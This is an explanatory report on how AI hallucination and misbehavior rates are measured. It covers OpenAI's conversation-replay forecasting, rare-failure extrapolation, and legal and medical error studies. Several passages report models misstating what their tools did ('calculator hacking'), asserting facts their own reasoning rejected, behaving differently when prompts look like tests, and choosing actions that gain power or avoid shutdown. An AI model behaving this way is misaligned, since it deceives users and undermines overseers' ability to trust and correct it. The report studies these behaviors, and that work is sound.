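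Kaur points out a limitation of the paper: LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, but the people most likely to cause serious harm send deliberate attacks. AdvBench could be far from ordinary messages and still be close to real attacks, as its makers intended. This limitation matters less for hallucinations, which mostly affect people asking sincere questions, so a sample of ordinary messages is the right comparison.

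Much of Kaur's statistical advice is also useful for factual tests. When a test finds no failures in n independent prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that limit is 0.57%. If the invented model had made no errors on its 100 ordinary requests, its error rate on such requests could still have been as high as about 3%, and its usage rate as high as about 4%.

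That limit assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a test has m prompts per template and the correlation between their results is ρ, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. If the 100 ordinary requests were ten versions each of ten templates, with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as only about 53 independent prompts. This loss is separate from the one caused by unequal weights, and both can occur in the same test.

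Kaur also gives an example of a rate with an unclear denominator. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. A factual test would have the same problem if it asked each question five times and reported only how many questions the model ever got wrong.

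Kaur's most pessimistic conclusion concerns very rare harms. If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, testers need nearly 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Hallucinations in ordinary use are common enough that testers need far fewer. At the invented model's usage rate of 2.26%, a random sample of 1,000 real prompts would contain about 23 errors, which would place the true rate between about 1.5% and 3.4%. The invented test also has 1,000 prompts, but it gave a wider range, 1.3% to 6.5%. The random sample wouldn't need weights either, because each kind of prompt would already appear about as often as people send it.

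## Predicting real-use rates by replaying conversations

A company with its own chat logs can skip reweighting and run a new model on a random sample of real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations to test how well this method predicts a model's behavior after release, and whether scores on hard prompts predict it as well. Nearly all the behaviors they counted are forms of misconduct, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. They did not measure a general rate of factual errors.

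### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each message, including the current model's answer. The new model then answers the message, and a grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the answer for each kind of misbehavior. If it labels 20 out of 200,000 answers as harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations the same way and compare the actual rates with the forecasts.

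An automated audit also searches the replayed answers for misbehavior that nobody was tracking. In a retrospective test, it found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It leaves out business accounts, coding agents, users who don't share their data for training, and any conversation with an attached file, such as a contract uploaded by a lawyer.

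For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 categories on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

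### Replay against hard prompts

In the most widely quoted result, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where a category's real rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. A baseline that OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts was right in 54% of them. This baseline is the Production Benchmarks set from OpenAI's system cards, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. If a new model failed on more of these prompts than its predecessor, the baseline predicted that the misbehavior would become more common in use.

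The percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. The forum post announcing *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes them to the GPT-5.4 study, but the 13 cases come from three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. For those four, replay gave four correct predictions and the hard prompts gave two.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. That is reasonable for judging whether the test gave any warning, since the real rate rose about 18-fold with GPT-5.1, although only to 2 per 100,000 responses. But a tie is different from a prediction in the wrong direction. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts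 in seven, and the two methods disagreed only twice. When the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, the hard prompts did slightly better. They were right in nine cases out of 14, and replay was right in eight.

Replaying conversations probably predicted large changes better than the hard prompts did, but 13 cases are too few to tell how much better. OpenAI also didn't design the hard prompts for forecasting. The comparison is still useful, because people often take a better score on a hard test to mean fewer failures in ordinary use.

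### Converting hard-test rates into real ones

In the same data, elicited and usage rates can be far apart. The table gives both rates for GPT-5.4 in five of the nine categories that have them.

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in real responses | Hard rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
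| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

No single divisor would convert the first column into the second. Dividing by ten, as OpenAI does for its test of biased answers, would give a rate about six times too high for sexual content and more than 100 times too high for graphic violence. For non-violent wrongdoing it would give zero, although the real rate was about one response in 9,000.

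Williams and colleagues tried a more careful conversion. For each category, they fitted a straight line to three earlier models' failure rates on the hard prompts and in real use, with both rates on logarithmic scales. They used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's real rate from its hard-prompt result. In seven of the nine categories, the estimate was within about a factor of two of the real rate. The estimates were further off for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing, the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 11.4.

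Replay came closer to the real rate in six of the nine categories. Its median error was about 1.5-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for the converted scores. So a hard test can give a rough usage rate if models still fail on it and the developer knows the real rates for earlier models, which outsiders usually don't know.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts and an average of 1.75-fold. If a forecast of 1,000 failures per million responses is off by 1.75-fold, the true number is either 1,750 or about 570. The forecasts are accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a 20% improvement.

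Some forecasts were much worse than average. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A simpler forecast, that each kind of misbehavior would be as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the measure the team had registered in advance was no better. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. However, a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

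Replay is most useful when a rate changes between models. The rate at which models misstated what their tools had done roughly tripled, from 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. Replay had predicted 198, much closer than the 65 predicted by assuming no change.

To find out where the errors came from, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the prompts were from the same period, any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay setup or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the setup. If the team had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because it suggests people's requests didn't change enough between the two models to ruin the forecasts.

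Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. A web search may return different pages a month later, and a coding agent can change files as it works. For coding tasks, the researchers gave another model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool calls, and had it imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4-based judge then compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

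OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports a median error of 1.2-fold when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. That figure measures only how well the setup reproduces ChatGPT, so the error of a full forecast could be larger. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much in the meantime, and an unchecked forecast doesn't establish the rate in real use. OpenAI still uses the method and includes it in *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3.

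Real-use rates also change after release. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next. Changes in ChatGPT's built-in instructions and in what people ask may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations available, which should help but can't account for a new feature or a major news event.

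### Prompts that look like tests

A model may act differently when a prompt looks like a test. Replay avoids this problem, which reweighting can't fix. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the items in conventional evaluations. Signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

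In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behavior in agent safety tests with their behavior in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

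A test can therefore overstate failures even if its prompts are no harder than real ones. Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, so it isn't clear how much this affects factual questions. The purpose of a question about an obscure award, for example, is hard to misunderstand.

### Fabricated facts are not all factual errors

The category closest to hallucination is "fabricated facts", which covers only cases where a model presents information as true although its reasoning indicates that the information is not true. A wrong date for a treaty would not count if nothing in the model's reasoning indicated that the date was wrong.

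GPT-5.4 did this in 322 of every 100,000 real responses, or about 0.3%. Replay had predicted 127. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have given a much better forecast. The team had originally registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 by mistake, which made replay look like the better forecast. They corrected the figure after seeing the outcomes.

The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 covers only responses that state something the model's reasoning had rejected, so it is not the model's overall hallucination rate. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses to representative prompts contained a major factual error, about 15 times the rate. The models and prompts differ, but most of the gap probably exists because the second figure counts major factual errors of any kind.

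OpenAI could use replay to forecast factual errors, and its summary says the method could apply to any property of a model in use. The August 2025 tests, which ran new models on representative prompts, resembled the first half of the procedure. The second half would be to measure the same error rate in real conversations after release.

Factual errors are common, so a much smaller sample would be enough, but labeling would be harder because the grader would have to look up claims instead of recognizing abuse or reading the model's reasoning. Replay also can't reveal a grader's consistent mistakes. If a grader misses half of all factual errors both before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate can match even though both are half the true rate.

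### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI also tested replay on public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is based on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final answers for these conversations, then compared the rates in 19 categories with real ChatGPT rates.

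The estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a threefold error means an estimate of 1 in 333 or 1 in 3,000. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

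These are good results for conversations two or three years old. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, which carry out longer tasks using tools. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6-fold. An outsider who replayed WildChat would get the least reliable estimates for a group that includes fabricated facts, the category closest to hallucination. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which the definition of fabricated facts depends on.

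### Real conversations with a 31% error rate

Outsiders can check the answers in public conversations directly for factual errors. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) did this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection that Kaur compared with harmful test prompts. Each conversation has two questions and two answers. People read all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%).

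Although nobody wrote these prompts to make a model fail, the rate is far higher than GPT-5 Thinking's on ChatGPT prompts. The main reason is probably that the conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from 25 weaker models of that period. Real prompts make the mix of questions more realistic, but a weak model will still get many of them wrong. The rate reached 60% for math problems and for questions about dates and times.

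The 31.4% figure is also based on a broader definition of hallucination than this report's. It includes 85 answers that conflicted with the user's request. In one, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug's effects instead, which doesn't answer the question but isn't necessarily false. Of the 800 answers, 157 (19.6%) conflicted with known facts.

The 31.4% rate also depends on how Ren and colleagues selected conversations. They kept only those in English with exactly two questions, removed toxic ones, and then dropped groups of conversations that mainly involved writing stories or code. That last step cut the pool from about 48,000 to 25,600. If the dropped conversations contained no hallucinations, the rate for the larger pool would be about 17%. The true rate is probably higher than that, since code can contain invented functions. The researchers also chose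 the conversations closest to the center of each topic group, which favors typical requests over unusual ones.

The labels are uncertain too. Three people independently labeled the first 200 conversations and reached only moderate agreement, and one of them labeled the other 200 alone.

Hallucinations clustered within conversations, so a user who got one was more likely than average to get another. If hallucinations had been independent, about 53% of conversations would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 40.8%, because 88 conversations had a hallucination in both answers.

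A natural next step is to replay these questions with current models and check the new answers. The results would still reflect what people asked in 2023, but they would measure factual errors instead of misconduct, and anyone could repeat the test.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. To measure those, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting the result with importance weights.

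Jones and colleagues offer a way to predict such failures without seeing them. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small sample, then measure how fast that probability rises among the riskiest queries and extend the trend.

They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution follows one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest looks like. Jones and colleagues assume a shape called the Gumbel distribution and convert each probability p into a score:

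score = −log(−log p).

If the assumption holds, the score of the riskiest queries rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 0.5% chance. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −6.9 and −5.3, so the second is closer to zero by a factor of about 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 again for each tenfold increase in the number of queries gives a probability of about 1.7% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 4.4% for the riskiest in 100,000, although the sample contained no query that risky.

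Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within tenfold of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were very far off.

In another experiment, without attacks, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which might give it more power or keep it from being shut down. Some instructions made this bad choice much more likely than others, although none asked for it. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by about five percentage points on average.

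With enough use, ordinary people will encounter rare failures. At a billion responses a day, a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious failure per response means about 100 such failures daily, even if nobody asks for anything strange.

These forecasts apply only to more queries of the same kind as the sample, so a forecast based on generated attacks applies only to further attacks. The largest extrapolations were about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also used risk estimates for individual queries to forecast the worst case among new ones, but they split 7,725 queries 30% to 70%, so the new set was little more than twice as large. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If paraphrases of the same original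 ended up in both sets, the forecasts were easier than they would be for unrelated queries.

For factual errors, forecasting the worst query is rarely useful, because even a small sample may include a question that the model almost always gets wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did when counting letters. It would be more useful to forecast the share of prompts that the model gets wrong more than half the time. Jones and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for dangerous chemical and biological information, and they were off by a factor of about six to seven on average.

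## Legal and medical tools: error rates where one mistake is costly

Lawyers and doctors use AI tools for work in which one false statement can lose a case or injure a patient. Published hallucination rates for such work run from about 1.5% to more than 80%. Much of that range comes from researchers giving the models different tasks and dividing the number of errors by different totals.

### Legal research tools in 2024

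*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three products sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three look up relevant legal documents, then have a language model write an answer from them. Both companies had advertised this approach as a way to avoid hallucinations.

The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of 202 queries, with Westlaw's tool at the top of that range. Magesh and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one query in six, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of queries, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination,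 compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

Longer answers explain some of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same chance of error per word, about 26% of its responses would have contained a hallucination instead of 17%. That increase is roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

Eighty of the queries were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 had false premises. One assumed that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

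The tools were most accurate on the 22 false-premise queries, partly because they got credit for reporting that they had found no relevant sources. A vendor could fairly object that lawyers rarely ask such questions, but excluding them would have lowered the tools' measured accuracy.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted most of the queries themselves, and nobody outside the companies knows how often lawyers ask each kind. The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% therefore don't measure how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use. But they aren't inflated in the way SimpleQA's error rates are, because the researchers registered their queries before they knew which ones the tools would get wrong.

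LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and said it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. In practice, this means that the link leads to a real document. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case decided by a different judge. The citation meets LexisNexis's standard, although the answer is false. The Stanford figures describe products from spring 2024, so they are a poor guide to what either company sells now.

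### Court filings with invented citations

Some lawyers have filed court briefs without noticing that they cited cases an AI model made up. In a well-known early example, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

A count of court filings with false AI-generated citations doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations they caught before filing. If lawyers' use of AI tripled while the error rate halved, the count would rise by 50% even though the tools had improved.

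The count of invented cases also leaves out errors that are harder to find. An opposing lawyer can discover within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but may take longer to notice that a real case says the opposite of what a brief claims. Westlaw's tool made this kind of mistake with *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision about fraudulently obtained loans. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

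### Planted errors in medical cases

The highest medical hallucination rates come from tests in which researchers put a false detail into the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 study, led by Mahmud Omar, in which researchers gave chatbots fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A model avoided an error by expressing doubt, flagging the detail or leaving it out.

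*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports a test of six models on 300 cases. With no special instructions, the models' hallucination rates ranged from roughly 50% to 83% and averaged 66%. GPT-4o did best, at 53%. A one-line warning in the prompt that the information might contain inaccuracies cut the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers less varied, had little effect.

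A warning made an even larger difference for a newer model. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that GPT-5 accepted the planted detail in 65% of runs by default but only 7.67% with a prompt designed to prevent the error. GPT-5 therefore did worse than GPT-4o without a warning, but better with one if the two warnings were similar. An AI tool bought by a hospital comes with the developer's own instructions, so the default rate may not apply to it.

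However, the test can't show whether the warning makes models flag correct details as doubtful. Every case contained a false detail, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. In a clinic, that model might flag a rare disease that the patient really has. Measuring this would require some cases with unusual but correct details.

Two 2026 studies used more models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one that gave nine models more than a million prompts, including real hospital discharge summaries to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. The researchers varied the wording from neutral to emotional or leading to test whether models accept false claims more readily in some styles.

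The second study tested 20 models on prepared clinical instructions. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that the models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time without a safety reminder and 10.1% of the time with one. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. Nordqvist notes that the study didn't measure how often harmful decisions occur in a working hospital. The 16.6% rate of harmful choices can't be compared with the earlier 66% to show progress, because the 66% measured how often models accepted invented facts.

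### AI-written notes checked sentence by sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. GPT-4 wrote medical notes from transcripts of consultations, a routine job for AI tools in clinics. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support.

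The doctors classified 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations were most common in the note's treatment plan, where a colleague might act on them directly.

Although the task was ordinary, the 1.47% rate comes from experiments rather than everyday use. Most of the consultations were mock ones recorded for research. The rate combines 18 experiments, each with 25 notes, that tested different prompts and procedures, some of which failed. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed facts from the transcript before writing each note, and its 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best set-ups produced three. If the notes were about the same length in every experiment, the rates for those two experiments would be about 7.5% and 0.4%.

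No clinic would use the mixture of setups in the 18 experiments, which also include one in which clinicians wrote the notes and another that started with a deliberately bad note to see whether a second pass by the model would fix it. All of the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, so the company has an interest in a low rate, although the paper does report the experiments that went badly.

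A rate for one set-up would be more useful to a clinic. The prompt the authors favored for ordinary notes produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, or 4%. That sample is too small to measure the rate well, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 20%.

### Comparing 66% with 1.5%

The planted-error study reported a hallucination rate 45 times as high as the note-writing study's, but much of the difference arises because the two studies used different denominators.

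| | Planted-error study | Note-writing study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Interpret a fictional case | Write a note from a transcript |
| Models | Six, including GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| False detail added to the input | In every case | No |
| Errors are a share of | Responses | Sentences |
| Rate | 66% on average | 1.47% |

The notes averaged about 29 sentences. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would have at least one hallucination and about 17% would have a major one if errors were independent. The true shares are probably lower, because the errors clustered in the less successful experiments. The highest possible shares, with every error in a different note, are 42% for any hallucination and 19% for a major one.

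The gap is closer to twofold than 45-fold when measured per document. A clinic that read "1.5%" as the share of faulty notes would badly underestimate how much checking its doctors have to do.

The two studies also treat false details in the input differently. Suppose a patient in a transcript mentions a disease that doesn't exist. A note that records the remark accurately contains no hallucination by Asgari and colleagues' definition, because the transcript supports it. Omar's team would probably count the same sentence as a hallucination if it presented the disease as real. Reducing one rate could therefore leave the other unchanged.

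### How often real records contain false details

To turn the 66% into an estimate for ordinary use, a hospital would need to know how often doctors type or paste false details into a model. Medical Economics lists typing errors, mistakes copied forward from older notes, and misheard symptoms as possible causes, but doesn't give their frequencies.

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that medical notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. But those errors are probably things like a wrong date or the wrong dose of a real drug, since doctors rarely have reason to write down an invented disease.

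The planted-error rate may not apply to these everyday errors either. A model can in principle recognize a made-up disease, because no medical text mentions it. But if the notes say a patient takes 10 mg of a drug when the patient actually takes 20 mg, and both are normal doses, the model can't detect the error from the record alone. Models might accept nearly all errors of that kind, and so might a doctor who hadn't met the patient.

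The share of responses affected in ordinary use depends heavily on which errors in prompts count. Suppose, hypothetically, that one prompt in 1,000 contained an invented term. If models accepted 66% of them, about 0.07% of responses would be affected. If instead one prompt in 20 contained an ordinary mistake and models accepted the same share, the figure would be 3.3%. The 2026 study with real discharge summaries doesn't show how often such errors actually occur, because the researchers added the false recommendations themselves. To find out, doctors would have to check a random sample of records against the facts about each patient.

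### Weighting errors by severity

Expected harm extends the usage-rate formula by weighting errors by their severity:

expected harm per prompt = Σ μ(c) × e(c) × s(c).

The first two terms are again how often each kind of prompt occurs and the probability of an error on it. The new term, s(c), is the average harm caused by an error on that kind of prompt.

In this invented example, a hospital's assistant receives 100,000 prompts. The harm from an error is measured in points, and a minor inconvenience counts as one point.

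| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Error rate | Wrong answers | Points per error | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Ordinary clinical questions | 9,900 | 3% | 297 | 10 | 2,970 |
| Emergencies | 100 | 30% | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,227 | | 33,870 |

Emergencies account for 0.1% of the prompts and 2.4% of the errors, but those errors cause 89% of the harm. Halving the error rate on emergencies would reduce total harm by 44% but lower the overall error rate only from 1.23% to 1.21%. Halving the error rate on everything else would reduce harm by only 6%, but a developer who tracked only the overall error rate would choose this improvement because it would cut that rate to 0.63%.

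This result depends on the chosen point values. If an error in an emergency were worth 100 points instead of 1,000, errors in emergencies would cause 44% of the harm. The example also assumes that nobody catches any errors. If staff caught 95% of the errors in emergencies and none of the others, the remaining emergency errors would cause less harm than errors on ordinary clinical questions.

Asgari and colleagues used a simpler version of this calculation, modeled on safety assessments for medical devices. They sorted each kind of major error into five categories of likelihood and five of harm, from minor injury to multiple deaths, and combined the two into a risk score. This avoids assigning a number to a death, but the categories are coarse. The lowest likelihood category covers everything below 1%, so an error that occurs in one note in 200 is rated as likely as one that occurs in one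 note in 200,000, although in a million notes the first would occur 5,000 times and the second five times.

Their results also show that a hallucination rate can miss many major errors. GPT-4 failed to include 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and the doctors judged 286 of these omissions to be major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors. A doctor who never learns that a patient mentioned chest pain may do as much harm as one who reads about a symptom the patient didn't have.

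*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on AI summaries, cites a review of 30 medical studies in which only one analyzed the risk to patients. It also gives published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. A range that wide is of little use to a hospital unless each rate is reported with its task and denominator.

### The case for testing rare, dangerous prompts

In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain one emergency on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. A hospital that relied on such a sample would learn almost nothing about the prompts that cause most of the harm. It needs a separate test made up of emergencies. OpenAI created its set of high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts for the same reason.

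Researchers tested a widely used AI tool, launched in January 2026, that advises the public on how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool may fail to send people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. Most people who ask such a tool about a headache don't have a brain hemorrhage, so its average accuracy could be high even if it missed many of those who do.

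Professionals also see more hard cases than the public does, so a hard test may be close to their ordinary use. A lawyer has little reason to pay for help with a rule that every lawyer knows. Magesh and colleagues designed their 70 questions about jurisdictions and recent changes to resemble the live disputes that lawyers research, and hallucination rates on these were slightly higher than on the general questions.

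Magesh and colleagues worry that people who represent themselves in court are more exposed to chatbots' tendency to accept a false premise. For example, a worried tenant is probably more likely than a landlord's lawyer to ask which law lets a landlord change the locks without notice. The objection that customers rarely ask such questions is therefore stronger for a product sold to law firms than for a free chatbot.

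### What hard tests can't settle

To decide whether a tool saves time, a manager needs to know how many errors staff would have to find in notes from the clinic's own consultations. At the combined rates in Asgari and colleagues' study, a clinic that produces 200 notes a day would have to find about 37 major hallucinations and 127 major omissions each day. With the study's best structured-output prompt, which produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, the figures would be about 16 and zero. A hard test, such as the one with planted errors that produced the 66% rate, doesn't show how much checking a tool will require.

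A fair comparison between AI and people also requires both to do the same work. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts made fewer errors than human note-takers, but they compared the AI's major errors with a published average for people that covers errors of any severity, which favors the AI. With minor errors included, their best structured-output prompt still did better, with 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, against one error and four omissions for people. However, the human figures come from another study, which may have counted errors differently. One of the experiments allows a fairer comparison because the company's own clinicians also wrote notes. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

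Planted-error tests usually lack a human comparison. A tired doctor might also accept an invented lab test in a patient's file. Without knowing how often that happens, a hospital can't tell whether a model that accepts 23% of invented details makes its doctors' decisions safer or more dangerous.

Studies of clinical use are scarce. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that only two had measured hallucinations or errors and that none had followed the use of a model in real care. One of the two reported no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers, but with so few questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The review also cites the planted-error result, which it correctly describes as the share of *fabricated clinical inputs* that models elaborated on.

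### What courts and regulators ask for

The legal profession's first rules on AI mainly governed lawyers' conduct. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, and the bar associations of California, New York and Florida had issued guidance on using it safely and ethically. Lawyers also have a duty to supervise work done for a client. These rules don't depend on a tool's error rate, since a lawyer who files an invented case is responsible for it however rarely the tool invents one.

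Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers nonetheless need error rates to follow such rules sensibly. Checking every claim in an answer can take longer than doing the research without AI, so lawyers need to know which tasks require the most care. The companies had published no evidence for their claims, and Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool before the first results came out.

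Asgari and colleagues modeled their approach on medical device assessments, which consider how likely a hazard is and how much harm it would do. Estimating the likelihood requires an error rate from ordinary use, and estimating the harm requires a test of dangerous cases. Omar's team hopes that regulators will use planted details as a stress test before a tool reaches patients. This would be a reasonable requirement, because the test is easy to run and shows whether a simple safeguard works. However, the result does not predict how often the tool will mislead a doctor.

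### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Wrong answers about voting can also do irreparable damage. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test in which the consulting firm Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voter questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarized NPR's report.

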